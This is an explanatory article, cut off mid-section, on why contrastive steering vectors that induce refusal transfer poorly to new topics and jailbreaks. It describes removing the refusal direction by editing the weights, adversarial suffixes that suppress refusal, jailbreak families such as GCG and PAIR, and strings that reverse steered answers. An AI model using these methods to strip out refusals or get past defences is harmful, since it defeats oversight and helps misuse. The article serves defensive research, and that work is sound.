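# Why steering vectors built from contrastive prompts carry over poorly to new topics and jailbreak types

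## What is a contrastive-prompt steering vector, and how is it meant to stop harmful answers?

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal state while it runs, to change what it writes. One popular use is to make models refuse harmful requests. Developers already train chat models to refuse requests for help with malware, fraud or violence, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which reword or disguise a harmful request so that the model answers it anyway. A steering vector is meant to add another defence without retraining the model. To build one, researchers run the model on some harmful prompts and some harmless ones, average its internal state over each group, and subtract one average from the other. They then add the result to the model's internal state whenever it answers. The method is called contrastive because it compares the two groups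 of prompts.

Whether the steering vector still works on prompts unlike those in the two groups depends on details of the method that are easy to overlook.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, usually of several thousand numbers. The vector then goes through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network, the MLP, then processes the token by itself. Both steps add their output to the vector, and neither replaces it. Writing $x_i^{(l)}$ for the vector of token $i$ as it enters layer $l$:

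$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and they call its value at one layer and one token an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

Steering is possible because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a vector added at a middle layer carries through to the later ones. For steering to be useful, concepts such as refusal must also correspond, at least roughly, to directions in the space of activations, so that moving the activations along a direction strengthens or weakens the concept. Many researchers work on that assumption.

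A chat model receives the user's text inside a template whose last few tokens mark the end of the request and the start of the reply. These tokens come after the whole request, so their activations can draw on all of it. This makes them a natural place to look for whatever determines if the model answers or refuses.

### The recipe

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, gave the version that later work on refusal keeps returning to. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at every layer, at each template token after the instruction. For one layer and one token position, with $H$ the harmful set and $B$ the harmless set, the difference in means is

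$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H} x(t) \; - \; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} x(t)$$

A researcher can then do two things with $r$. Addition pushes an activation along it, with a strength $\alpha$:

$$x' = x + \alpha r$$

Removal by projection deletes whatever part of the activation already lies along it, using the same direction scaled to length one, $\hat{r} = r / \lVert r \rVert$:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^{\top} x)$$

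Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of thousands. Two harmful prompts give (3,2) and (5,2), and two harmless prompts both give (1,1). The means are (4,2) and (1,1), so the steering vector, which is the difference between them, is (3,1). Adding half of it to a harmless activation gives (1,1) + (1.5,0.5) = (2.5,1.5), midway between the two means. Adding all of it gives (4,2), the harmful mean.

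Removal subtracts the part of an activation that lies along the vector. For the harmless mean (1,1), that part is (1.2,0.4), and subtracting it leaves (−0.2,0.6). For the harmful mean (4,2), the result is also (−0.2,0.6). Removal always makes the two means equal, because they differ by exactly the vector whose direction is removed.

Adding the full vector to the harmful prompt at (5,2), which is already further out than average, moves it to (8,3), well beyond anything in the source data. Addition shifts every input by the same amount, regardless of how much of the behaviour is already present. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) makes this its main criticism of addition, and argues that the strength setting alone may therefore not determine how the model behaves.

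The recipe yields one candidate vector for every layer and token position, so Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on 32 further harmful and 32 further harmless prompts to choose one. They ranked the vectors by how much removing each one lowered the odds of a refusal. They discarded any vector that failed to produce refusals when added, any that noticeably changed the model's output on harmless prompts when removed, and any from the last fifth of the layers, where a vector might only block the word "I" at the start of "I cannot". The chosen layers ranged from about a quarter of the way up the model (21 of 80 in Llama-2 70B) to about three quarters (62 of 80 in Qwen 72B).

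This procedure picks the vector whose removal best suppresses refusal. A defence instead relies on adding the vector to induce refusal, and for that the candidates only had to pass a minimum threshold. The vector chosen for Llama-3 70B barely passed: adding it on harmless prompts gave average log-odds of refusal of 0.126, close to even odds, compared with 7.681 for the 8B model of the same family.

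### Which prompts to contrast

The formula accepts any two groups of prompts, and researchers fill them in quite different ways.

The simplest approach uses two unmatched sets, in which no harmful prompt is paired with a particular harmless one. In the recipe above, the harmful prompts came from AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023, three collections of harmful requests, and the harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The harmful prompts include requests to write a computer virus or run a phishing scam, while the harmless ones include requests for a Memorial Day speech or the benefits of going to college.

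The two prompts in a matched pair ideally differ in only one respect, such as asking how to get into your own locked car and how to get into a stranger's. Pairing doesn't change the calculation, because with groups of equal size, the average of the pairwise differences equals the difference of the group averages, however the prompts are paired. Pairing affects the vector only through the choice of prompts, which determines which unwanted differences (length, phrasing, subject) cancel out and which remain.

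Multiple-choice pairs take this to its limit. In contrastive activation addition, or CAA, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, introduced, and which some later papers cite as Rimsky et al., both prompts in a pair contain the same question and the same two answer options. Only the final letter differs: one prompt ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, the other with the letter of its opposite. With $a_L$ for the activation at layer $L$ on that letter, $p$ for the question, and $c_p$ and $c_n$ for the two letters,

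$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c_p,\,c_n) \in D} \left[\, a_L(p, c_p) - a_L(p, c_n) \,\right]$$

If the answer showing the behaviour were always labelled A, the method would mostly produce a vector for the letter A. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) therefore shuffled the letters when they reused the method in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*.

A researcher can also sort prompts by whether the model refused them. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the same formulas for difference in means, addition and removal, but contrasts BeaverTails prompts that the model refused with prompts it did not refuse. This differs slightly from contrasting harmful and harmless prompts, because models refuse some harmless requests and answer some harmful ones.

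The prompt collections are uneven. AdvBench has 520 prompts, all written by a language model, and Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, counted 24 that ask for bomb-making instructions. A mean over such a set gives more weight to the requests it repeats. For *HarmBench*, another widely used collection, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) read the usage policies of four AI companies and then designed 510 harmful behaviours by hand, in seven categories ranging from cybercrime to harassment. Researchers mostly use it for testing, although the 32 harmful prompts used to choose the layer above also came from it.

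### The single refusal direction

The method became popular because a single vector could change a model's behavior so much. Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, another test collection. Removing the direction at every layer and token made them refuse less often and produce unsafe answers. In a test on 100 harmless Alpaca instructions, adding the vector at a single layer made the models begin to refuse. For example, when asked about the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined to answer on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

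They also made the removal permanent by editing the weights, which cost under five dollars of computing for a 70-billion-parameter model. After this edit, Qwen 14B gave harmful answers in 84.3% of HarmBench cases, about as many as under the strongest of the attacks tailored to each prompt. Scores on general-ability tests mostly stayed the same, but accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell in every model.

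The results were less uniform than the paper's title suggests. After the edit, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers 79.9% of the time without its standard system prompt, but only 22.6% with that prompt, which includes explicit safety instructions. The paper describes its work as an existence proof and allows that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. The literature review in *Minionese* (2026) describes later work that found several directions that each control refusal, and that separated the representation of harm from that of refusal.

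### From switching refusal off to keeping it on

Those experiments removed the direction from plain harmful requests and added it to plain harmless ones. A defender instead wants to add it to disguised harmful requests so that the model refuses them.

A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests why this might work. Arditi and colleagues took one adversarial suffix, a string of odd-looking text that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end, and attached it to 128 harmful instructions for Qwen 1.8B. Without the suffix, the model's activations had a large component along the refusal direction. A random suffix of the same length left that component large, but the adversarial suffix shrank it to about the level seen with harmless prompts. The attention heads that normally write to this direction also shifted their attention from the instruction to the suffix. If a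 jailbreak works by shrinking this component, restoring it should undo the jailbreak. However, Arditi and colleagues note that they tested only one suffix on one small model.

Steering along the refusal direction seems to change how models respond to jailbreaks, at least simple ones, even when the vectors weren't designed as a defence. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) built CAA vectors for traits such as sycophancy and openness, added them to six models, and measured how often two simple template jailbreaks succeeded. Vectors that pointed along the refusal direction lowered the success rate, while those that pointed against it raised it. Under one of the two attacks, the vectors' overlap with the refusal direction accounted for at least 85% of the variation in success rate in five of the models, but almost none in the smallest. When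 the researchers removed the refusal component from the vectors, their effect on jailbreaks shrank.

### The attacks

Six attack families recur in tests of steering defences, and Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Beyond the Support*, used all of them:

- GCG searches for a suffix, usually gibberish to a human reader, that makes the model comply.
- AutoDAN evolves longer jailbreak prompts that still read as ordinary prose.
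- GPTFuzz starts from jailbreak templates that people wrote and mutates them automatically.
- PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request again and again in light of the target's replies.
- TAP does much the same, but follows several lines of rewriting at once and drops the weak ones.
- FewShot, despite the name, should not be confused with attacks that fill the target's prompt with many examples. The source that Chen and colleagues cite for it is a 2022 paper by Perez and colleagues in which one language model writes test prompts to attack another.

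Papers group these attacks differently. Mazeika and colleagues distinguish attacks that optimise text directly, attacks that use a language model to do the optimising, and attacks built from templates. They place the Perez paper in the second group. Chen and colleagues count GCG, PAIR and TAP as optimisation and put FewShot with the long templates. The grouping matters for any claim about an "unseen" attack, because a defence built using examples of PAIR has to generalise much further to stop GCG than to stop TAP.

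### The measures

The attack success rate is the share of jailbreak attempts that obtain the harmful behaviour. In the notation of Mazeika and colleagues, $f_T(x_i)$ is the model's reply to attempt $x_i$, cut off after $T$ tokens, and a judge $c$ returns 1 if the reply exhibits behaviour $y$ and 0 if it does not:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\, y\big)$$

The measured success rate depends on the judge $c$. The simplest judge looks for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts every other reply as a successful attack. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), a review of 76 red-teaming studies, reprints a widely used phrase list under which any reply containing "never" or "is not" counts as a refusal. Mazeika and colleagues found that, with phrase matching, changing the number of tokens the model may generate can shift the rate by up to 30%.

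Phrase matching also errs in the other direction, because a reply can avoid every apology and still be useless. Souly and colleagues built the StrongREJECT score to catch this. A judge model marks whether the reply refused (1 or 0) and rates how specific and how convincing it was, each on a scale that runs from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

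Compared with human ratings of 1,361 replies, phrase matching overstated harm by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while StrongREJECT was off by 0.01. Phrase matching also ranked the jailbreak methods in an order closer to the reverse of the human ranking than to the human ranking itself.

Panickssery and colleagues observed that too large a steering multiplier degrades the model's text. How this affects the measured results depends on the judge. Phrase matching counts garbled output as a successful attack because it contains no apology, while StrongREJECT scores it close to zero, which counts as a success for the defence.

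Papers report both average StrongREJECT scores and success rates as percentages, but the two measure different things. An average score of 5% could mean five complete answers in a hundred attempts, or twenty answers that are each a quarter useful. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends that researchers state which measure they are using and whether "success" means non-refusal, a policy violation, real help towards a harmful goal, or a completed task.

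Steering a model so hard that it refuses everything would bring the success rate to zero, so these numbers need to be read alongside over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model turns down. Chen and colleagues measure over-refusal on OR-Bench, a set of harmless questions that are close to the boundary with harmful ones, such as questions that sound alarming. Before steering, Llama-3-8B refused 7.4% of the OR-Bench questions and Mistral-v2-7B refused 1.7%.

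### Reading a direction and steering with it

Researchers can use a direction to read a model's activations or to steer the model. Reading measures how much of the direction an activation $x$ contains, $\hat{r}^{\top}x$, and leaves the model unchanged. In the two-number example, this value is about 1.3 for the harmless mean and about 4.4 for the harmful mean, so a threshold between them would make a simple detector. A probe, a small classifier trained on activations, does the same job with a direction learned from labelled examples. Steering changes the activation in order to change what the model writes, and a direction that works for detection may not work for this.

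In the original CAA paper, Panickssery and colleagues used their refusal vector to score each token of a Llama 2 7B Chat reply to someone who wanted to break into a friend's Instagram account. As expected, "I cannot help" scored positive and the words describing the break-in scored negative. But steering the same model with the vector at the same layer had almost no effect on its open-ended answers. GPT-4 rated them for refusal out of ten, giving 4.60 when the vector was subtracted, 4.62 without steering, and 4.62 when it was added. On multiple-choice questions, the format used to build the vector, steering had a clear effect in the 13B model. The average probability of the refusing answer was 0.56 with the vector subtracted, 0.78 without steering, and 0.86 with it added. Other vectors built the same way did affect open-ended text (the one for corrigibility moved its rating from 2.30 to 4.70),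 so the format can't be the whole explanation.

### Two kinds of transfer

That was a change of answer format. The changes that matter for a defence against misuse are of two other kinds.

A steering vector built from prompts about phishing and hacking may be applied to a new topic, such as a plainly worded question about nerve agents. It fails there if the model handles different harms along different directions. It may also be applied to a familiar phishing request in a new format, such as one with a GCG suffix on the end. It then fails if the jailbreak moves the activation to a point from which adding a fixed vector cannot bring it back. Tan and colleagues study a third shift, in which extra instructions in the system or user message encourage or discourage the behaviour.

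Published tests rarely isolate one of these. Arditi and colleagues made sure their source and test prompts shared no instructions, but both sets include hacking, fraud and physical harm, so they tested new prompts more than new topics. Chen and colleagues took their harmful training requests from AdvBench and the toxic part of OR-Bench and tested on HarmBench requests under all six attacks, so both the requests and the format changed.

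## How reliably does a steering vector work on prompts unlike those it came from?

Most later work on this question builds on a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues, which has little to do with harmful requests. They built CAA vectors for 40 behaviours, including sycophancy, wealth-seeking, an interest in science and adherence to Hinduism, and tested them on two chat models, Llama-2-7b-chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-chat. Most of the questions came from Model-Written Evaluations, a collection of about 1,000 questions written by a language model for each of more than 100 behaviours. Later studies used much the same material. All of these studies are therefore evidence about steering in general, and a defence against jailbreaks could be more or less reliable than they suggest.

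### Steerability as a slope

Before the model picks one of the two answer letters, it computes a score for every possible next token, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. With $y_+$ for the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and $y_-$ for the other letter, the model's leaning is

$$m_{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(y_+) - \mathrm{logit}(y_-)$$

At zero the two letters are equally likely. At 2 the odds favour the behaviour by about 7 to 1, because $e^2 \approx 7.4$.

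Tan and colleagues add the vector at seven strengths $\lambda$, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and fit a straight line to the average logit difference at each strength. They call the slope of that line the steerability. The strengths are symmetric around zero and their squares sum to 7, so the least-squares slope simplifies to

$$s = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k} \lambda_k\, \bar{m}_{LD}(\lambda_k)$$

A steerability of 2 means each added unit of the vector multiplies the odds by about 7. Zero means the vector has no effect, and a negative value means it pushes the model away from the behaviour.

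Steerability is a slope, so it doesn't show where the logit difference starts. If the difference is −10 without steering, a steerability of 2 raises it to −7 at the highest strength, and the model still gives the same answer. A defender therefore needs to know the starting value as well as the steerability.

### Wrong-way effects on familiar prompts

Tan and colleagues first tested each vector on held-out questions from its own dataset, with the prompts unchanged, and computed a slope for each question. For every behaviour the slopes varied widely, and some were negative. The paper calls inputs with negative slopes anti-steerable. On several datasets almost half the inputs were anti-steerable, so the vector was almost as likely to push an answer away from the behaviour as towards it. The slopes for willingness to accept a new, neutral goal formed a single cluster around a high value. Those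 for preferring immediate rewards split into two clusters, and in some datasets with two clusters, one lay below zero.

The choice of layer doesn't seem to explain why some behaviours were difficult to steer. When the layer search was repeated on the worst datasets, the same layer was still best for almost all of them.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. Even with the answer letters shuffled, the vectors worked better when the answer showing the behaviour had a particular letter. That letter was B for the vector for accepting a neutral goal and A for the vector for a model's awareness of being a language model. In datasets with yes-or-no answers, steering generally worked better towards "Yes".

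The slope of the logit difference against steering strength depends on the label, so neither balancing the source data nor correcting the logits removes the problem. An ordinary bias toward A is easier to correct because it adds the same amount to the logit difference at every strength, which researchers can measure and subtract. The labels accounted for much of the variation between inputs on some datasets but left most of it unexplained on others. Tan and colleagues suspect that other features have similar effects, but letters and yes-or-no words are the easiest to check because each has only two values.

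### Changing one instruction

The researchers tested the vectors outside their source setting by changing the instructions around the questions. In the dataset on whether a model believes that humans are watching it, the normal system prompt asks only for a helpful, honest and concise assistant. The altered versions tell the model that it believes it is being watched, or that it believes it isn't, either in the system prompt or at the start of the user's message. In two of the four shifts, the vector comes from the normal prompt and is tested with a user message that encourages or suppresses the behaviour. In the other two, the source prompts encourage or suppress the behaviour through the system prompt, and the test prompts do the opposite through the user's message.

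To compare settings they define relative steerability. If $v_A$ is the vector from setting $A$ and $v_B$ the vector from the test setting $B$, then

$$s_{\mathrm{rel}} = \frac{s(v_A, B)}{s(v_B, B)}$$

Suppose a vector imported from another setting has a slope of 1.5 in the new setting, and a vector built there has a slope of 2. The relative steerability is 1.5/2 = 0.75, so the imported vector has three quarters of the effect of the one built there. All vectors are first scaled to the same length, so that a vector doesn't seem better just because it is longer.

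Behaviours that were easy to steer in the original setting mostly stayed easy to steer in new ones. The rank correlation between steerability in and out of distribution was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. A rank correlation only compares orderings, so it would still be 1 if every vector lost half its strength. On average the vectors were weaker out of distribution, especially in Qwen, and a few behaviours became much easier or harder to steer.

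The same behaviours tended to be steerable in both models, with a correlation of 0.769 in distribution and 0.586 under the shifts. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset.

Vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in the two settings. The correlation between the gap in unsteered behaviour and relative steerability was −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. Squaring these suggests that the gap accounts for only about 7% and 21% of the variation in ranks. The gap was much more strongly correlated with the cosine similarity of the vectors from the two settings, at −0.63 for Llama and −0.86 for Qwen. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for opposites. Settings that make the model behave differently therefore tend to yield different vectors, though a vector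 from one setting may still work reasonably well in the other.

Steering vectors transfer less well when a model isn't already doing what people want. That is a problem for anyone who wants to use steering to correct its behavior.

### Linear nearby, or linear everywhere

Steering assumes that concepts correspond to directions. Tan and colleagues connect their experiments to a strong form of that assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, in which each basic concept has the same direction for every input. They argue that most of the evidence for this hypothesis comes from in-distribution tests, which can only support a weaker claim.

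The argument rests on basic calculus. Let $f(x)$ be how strongly the model shows a behaviour when its activation is $x$. If $f$ is smooth and $\alpha$ is small, then

$$f(x + \alpha v) \approx f(x) + \alpha\, v \cdot \nabla f(x)$$

where $\nabla f(x)$ is the gradient, the direction in which $f$ rises fastest from $x$. Any smooth function looks linear if one stays close enough to a point. The effect of the vector, $v \cdot \nabla f(x)$, still depends on $x$. Only if $f$ is linear everywhere is the gradient the same for all inputs, so that a vector that works on one prompt works equally well on every other.

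A steering vector can have the opposite of its intended effect on prompts unlike its source prompts. Suppose the behaviour depends on the product of two features, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, and all the source prompts have $x_2 = 1$. Prompts that show the behaviour are at (1,1) and those that don't are at (−1,1), so the difference in means is (2,0). Adding half of this vector to an activation at (0,1) moves it to (1,1) and raises $f$ from 0 to 1. The vector would raise $f$ by the same amount wherever $x_2 = 1$, so it would pass a test on held-out prompts of that kind. But adding it to an activation at (0,−1) gives (1,−1) and lowers $f$ from 0 to −1.

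Tan and colleagues say that steering vectors need linearity everywhere to generalise well. That seems a little too strict, because a vector only has to push the right way on the prompts that matter, and a gently curved function would allow this. They also note that linearity may not be sufficient, since a concept could have a single direction that the contrastive method fails to find. The anti-steerable inputs within a single dataset suggest that, for some behaviours, one direction works on only part of the dataset.

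### Predicting success from the source activations

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for signs in the source activations that a vector would be unreliable. They used only one model, Llama-2-7b-chat, and 36 of the same datasets, building each vector from 250 questions and testing it on 500. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), describes the same experiments more fully.

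Their measures differ slightly from Tan and colleagues' slope. They add the vector once, at strength 1, and record how much the logit difference changes. An input counts as anti-steerable if the logit difference falls. About a third of all inputs were anti-steerable, with rates from 3% on the best dataset to 50% on the worst.

They found two properties that predict success. One is directional agreement, which measures how closely the individual pairs line up with their average. If $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the two activations of pair $i$, and the steering vector $s$ is the mean of these differences, then

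$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\Delta_i \cdot s}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert \, \lVert s \rVert}$$

If two contrastive pairs have differences (3,1) and (−1,1), the steering vector is their average, (1,1). Its cosine similarity is 0.89 with the first difference and 0 with the second, so it describes only the first pair well. Among real datasets, those whose pairs agreed more had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs.

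When the differences point in different directions, they partly cancel, so the steering vector, which is their average, is shorter than a typical difference. Braun found that a typical difference was about twice as long as the vector on the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long on the least steerable. If all the differences had the same length, their average cosine similarity with the vector would be the inverse of this ratio. That gives about 0.5, or an angle of 60 degrees, for the most steerable datasets, so even a good steering vector summarizes its pairs only loosely. For the least steerable, it gives less than 0.25.

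The other predictor is how well the two groups of activations separate along the steering vector. Braun and colleagues project every source activation onto the line through the two group means and compute the discriminability index,

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the means of the projected groups and $\sigma_+^2$ and $\sigma_-^2$ are their variances. The index counts how many standard deviations apart the groups are. If both groups are bell-shaped, a $d'$ of 1 leaves about 31% of each group on the wrong side of the midpoint, while a $d'$ of 4 leaves about 2%. The most steerable datasets formed two clean clusters and the least steerable ones overlapped heavily. Across the 36 datasets, a higher $d'$ went with larger effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs, and the correlations were statistically significant.

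Braun also used two standard classifiers, logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis, to look for directions that separate the groups better. Along the direction from discriminant analysis, the groups no longer overlapped, even for a behaviour that steered poorly. This is little evidence that the model represents such behaviours clearly and that the difference in means just misses the right direction. Braun plotted the same activations the classifiers had learned from, and there were only 1,000 of them, with 4,096 numbers each. With more dimensions than points, a linear classifier can almost always separate two groups perfectly, even with random labels.

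### Seven ways of writing the source prompts

The multiple-choice format may bring out the behaviour only weakly, in which case better source prompts would give better vectors. Braun and colleagues tested this by varying which of three elements the source prompts included: an answer letter already filled in, an instruction that encourages or discourages the behaviour, and five worked examples. They tried all seven combinations of one or more elements and kept the format of the test questions the same.

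None of the seven prompt types was clearly better than the rest. All seven moved the average answer in the intended direction, but each moved between 29% and 43% of inputs the wrong way. On the six most steerable datasets, the logit difference rose by an average of 2.12 to 3.15, depending on the prompt type, and 9.5% to 22.5% of inputs moved the wrong way. On the six least steerable datasets, about half the inputs moved the wrong way, and the average effect was negative for some prompt types.

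Vectors built for the same behaviour from the same questions, but in different formats, had pairwise cosine similarities from 0.07 (nearly at right angles) to 0.86. They still tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of prompt types. This agreement mostly disappeared on individual questions, where the effects of the vector built from worked examples alone were often negatively correlated with those of the others. Two vectors can therefore perform similarly on average while helping and harming different inputs.

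In the same experiment, adding an instruction or worked examples to the source prompts made the pairs' directions agree much more. With instructions and no filled-in answer, ten pairs were enough to settle the vector's direction almost completely. But the vectors from these changed prompts steered no better. One likely reason is that putting the same encouraging text in every positive prompt, and the same discouraging text in every negative one, adds the same component to every difference, even if it has little to do with the behaviour. Agreement is useful for comparing behaviours within one prompt format, but raising it by changing the format doesn't make a better vector.

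### Have these predictors faced a shift?

Braun tested the predictors only in distribution, on questions the thesis describes as independent draws from the same distribution as the source questions, and left the study of transfer to Tan and colleagues. The source and test formats do differ in the seven prompt types, but Braun and colleagues studied the two predictors mainly in the standard format.

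In principle, neither measure could give much warning of a shift, because both depend only on the source activations. In the example with $x_1 x_2$, the source prompts form two perfectly separate clusters and every pair agrees exactly, yet the vector has the opposite of its intended effect on prompts where $x_2$ is negative. Although a low score is a reason to distrust a vector, a high score means only that it will probably work on prompts like the source prompts.

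In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used $d'$ to choose which layer to steer in newer models. They tested five behaviours in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, but the source and test questions again came from the same datasets. In multiple-choice tests, trying only the three layers with the highest $d'$ achieved a median of 97% of the improvement available from searching 22 layers. For free-text answers, the figure was between 90% and 100%, depending on which tokens they used to build the vector.

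They also tested whether the position of a steered answer along the line between the two means shows if steering worked on that input, a check a defender would want on each input. In multiple-choice tests, the simplest format, the correlation between position and outcome was 0.92 or more for the three behaviours with high $d'$ and close to chance for the other two. In free text, the results were inconsistent for every way of building the vector.

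How easily a behaviour can be steered may depend on how the vector is built, as well as on the dataset. Vectors built by averaging activations over whole responses barely steered Qwen3.5 towards self-preservation. Even at the best layer, they raised a judge model's score only from 0.39 to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. Vectors built from activations at the last prompt token, under two opposing system prompts, raised the score from 0.41 to 0.99.

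### Entirely new questions

Tan and colleagues changed the instructions but kept the questions, while Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, changed the questions as well. They use "contrastive activation engineering" for any method that steers with the difference between two sets of activations. Using Model-Written Evaluations, they built CAA vectors in Llama 3 8B and 70B for personality traits, political bias and safety-related behaviours such as power-seeking.

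On held-out questions from the same collection, positive steering increased the behaviour on average, up to a strength of about 2 in the smaller model and 6 in the larger one. At higher strengths, the effect reversed as the text became incoherent.

To test steering out of distribution, Hao and colleagues had DeepSeek R1 write 540 questions resembling what users might ask, 60 for each of nine behaviours. Half asked for a choice between two options and half were open-ended. One power-seeking question asks whether leaders in a crisis should centralise decisions or rely on their team. Llama 3 70B rated each steered answer for the behaviour and for coherence, and the researchers multiplied the two ratings. They found no obvious effect of steering in either of the models they steered. At most, the behaviour rating rose slightly between steering strengths of −2 and 2, which they call a possible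 faint signal. They conclude that the method is reliable only in distribution.

Hao and colleagues' result is much bleaker than Tan and colleagues' correlations, probably in large part because the shift was larger. Adding a sentence to a familiar question is a small change, whereas Hao and colleagues changed the subject, the style and the answer format (from a single letter to free text) all at once. Their experiment therefore can't separate a failure on new questions from a failure in a new format. Hundia and colleagues later steered free text successfully with vectors built from free text, which suggests the format matters.

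Their scoring could also hide real effects. They averaged the results over all the behaviours, even though the effects on familiar questions differed greatly from one behaviour to another, so the average could hide a few vectors that worked. Multiplying by coherence lowers the combined score whenever steering damages the text, although they also looked at the behaviour ratings separately. They acknowledge that they never checked the judge model's ratings against human ones, and that none of the 540 questions came from real users. The result is good evidence that these vectors didn't have a large, general effect on new questions, but weaker evidence that none of them worked.

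### Why more prompts of the same kind stop helping

Hao and colleagues also varied the number of examples used to build each vector. The benefit of adding more levelled off at around 80 examples according to their abstract, or around 100 according to the main text. This difference is unimportant because they tested sizes from the Fibonacci sequence, which jumps from 55 to 89 to 144.

Braun's measurements on Llama 2 agree. For most of the 36 datasets, a vector from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with one from 500 pairs, and with 150 pairs it was above 0.95. Simple averaging roughly predicts these numbers. Suppose each difference is $r$ times as long as the true average and the deviations from that average are independent. After averaging $n$ pairs, the expected similarity to the true direction is about

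$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (r^2 - 1)/n}}$$

With $r = 4$, as on the poorly steerable datasets, this gives 0.93 for 100 pairs and 0.95 for 150. With $r = 2$, it gives 0.98 for 100 pairs, which fits Braun's finding that the vectors for steerable behaviours stabilise with fewer pairs.

The formula also shows that extra pairs reduce noise in the estimate of the average over the source collection. If that average points the wrong way for some other kind of prompt, a thousand more examples from the same collection will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong direction. Adding prompts of a different kind changes the average itself, and the 80-example finding doesn't show whether that helps.

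Vectors built from very small samples can harm a model's general performance. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, steering at strength 2 with a vector from a single pair lowered the 8B model's score by 31% relative to its baseline and the 70B model's by 60%. With five or more examples, the smaller model lost nothing, but the larger one still lost between 7% and 14%. This seems to conflict with Hao and colleagues' claim, based on how coherent the text remained, that larger models are damaged less by steering.

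### From personality questions to jailbreaks

The one-third share of anti-steerable inputs does not imply that a third of jailbreaks will get past a steering defence. None of these studies measured an attack success rate, and most of the behaviours are opinions or traits that a model can show to some degree. Refusal may be easier to steer. Arditi and colleagues changed refusal in 13 models using one direction per model, which would be hard to do if half the inputs moved the wrong way. But the CAA refusal vector that Panickssery and colleagues built for Llama 2 had almost no effect on free text.

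Some of the findings are still relevant to a defender. Tan and colleagues saw somewhat worse transfer when the unsteered model behaved very differently on the new prompts than on the original ones. A successful jailbreak produces this kind of difference, compared with the plain requests behind a typical vector. A good average result is also less reassuring in security than elsewhere, because an attacker can keep rewording a request until the vector fails on it.

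Hao and colleagues come closest to testing an attack. They used an automated search and found strings that reverse a steered model's answer to a multiple-choice question. One reads "upon further reflection and second thought, I reconsider!" followed by an asterisk. Although the search favoured natural wording, the strings were still improbable as English, and Hao and colleagues consider them unlikely to occur by chance. Attackers could still use such strings deliberately, as they do the gibberish suffixes that GCG produces, which are also improbable.

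## Is there one direction for harm, or does it change with the topic?

A vector built from phishing prompts should also work on a question about nerve agents if the model uses the same direction for both requests. This is hard to check by contrasting harmful with harmless prompts, because they usually differ both in whether the model represents the request as harmful and in whether it refuses. Cases where the model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one show which of the two a vector captures. The distinction matters because the direction for harmfulness seems to vary with the topic more than the direction for refusal does.

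### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Arditi and colleagues built their refusal vectors from activations at the template tokens that follow the instruction. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the last template token with the last instruction token in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

When the researchers deleted the template tokens, the share of AdvBench requests that the models refused fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3, and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2.

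At each of the two tokens, they computed the mean activation for harmful requests that the model refused, $\mu_{\text{refused harmful}}$, and for harmless requests that it answered, $\mu_{\text{answered harmless}}$. They then scored any other activation $h$ by which mean it resembled more:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

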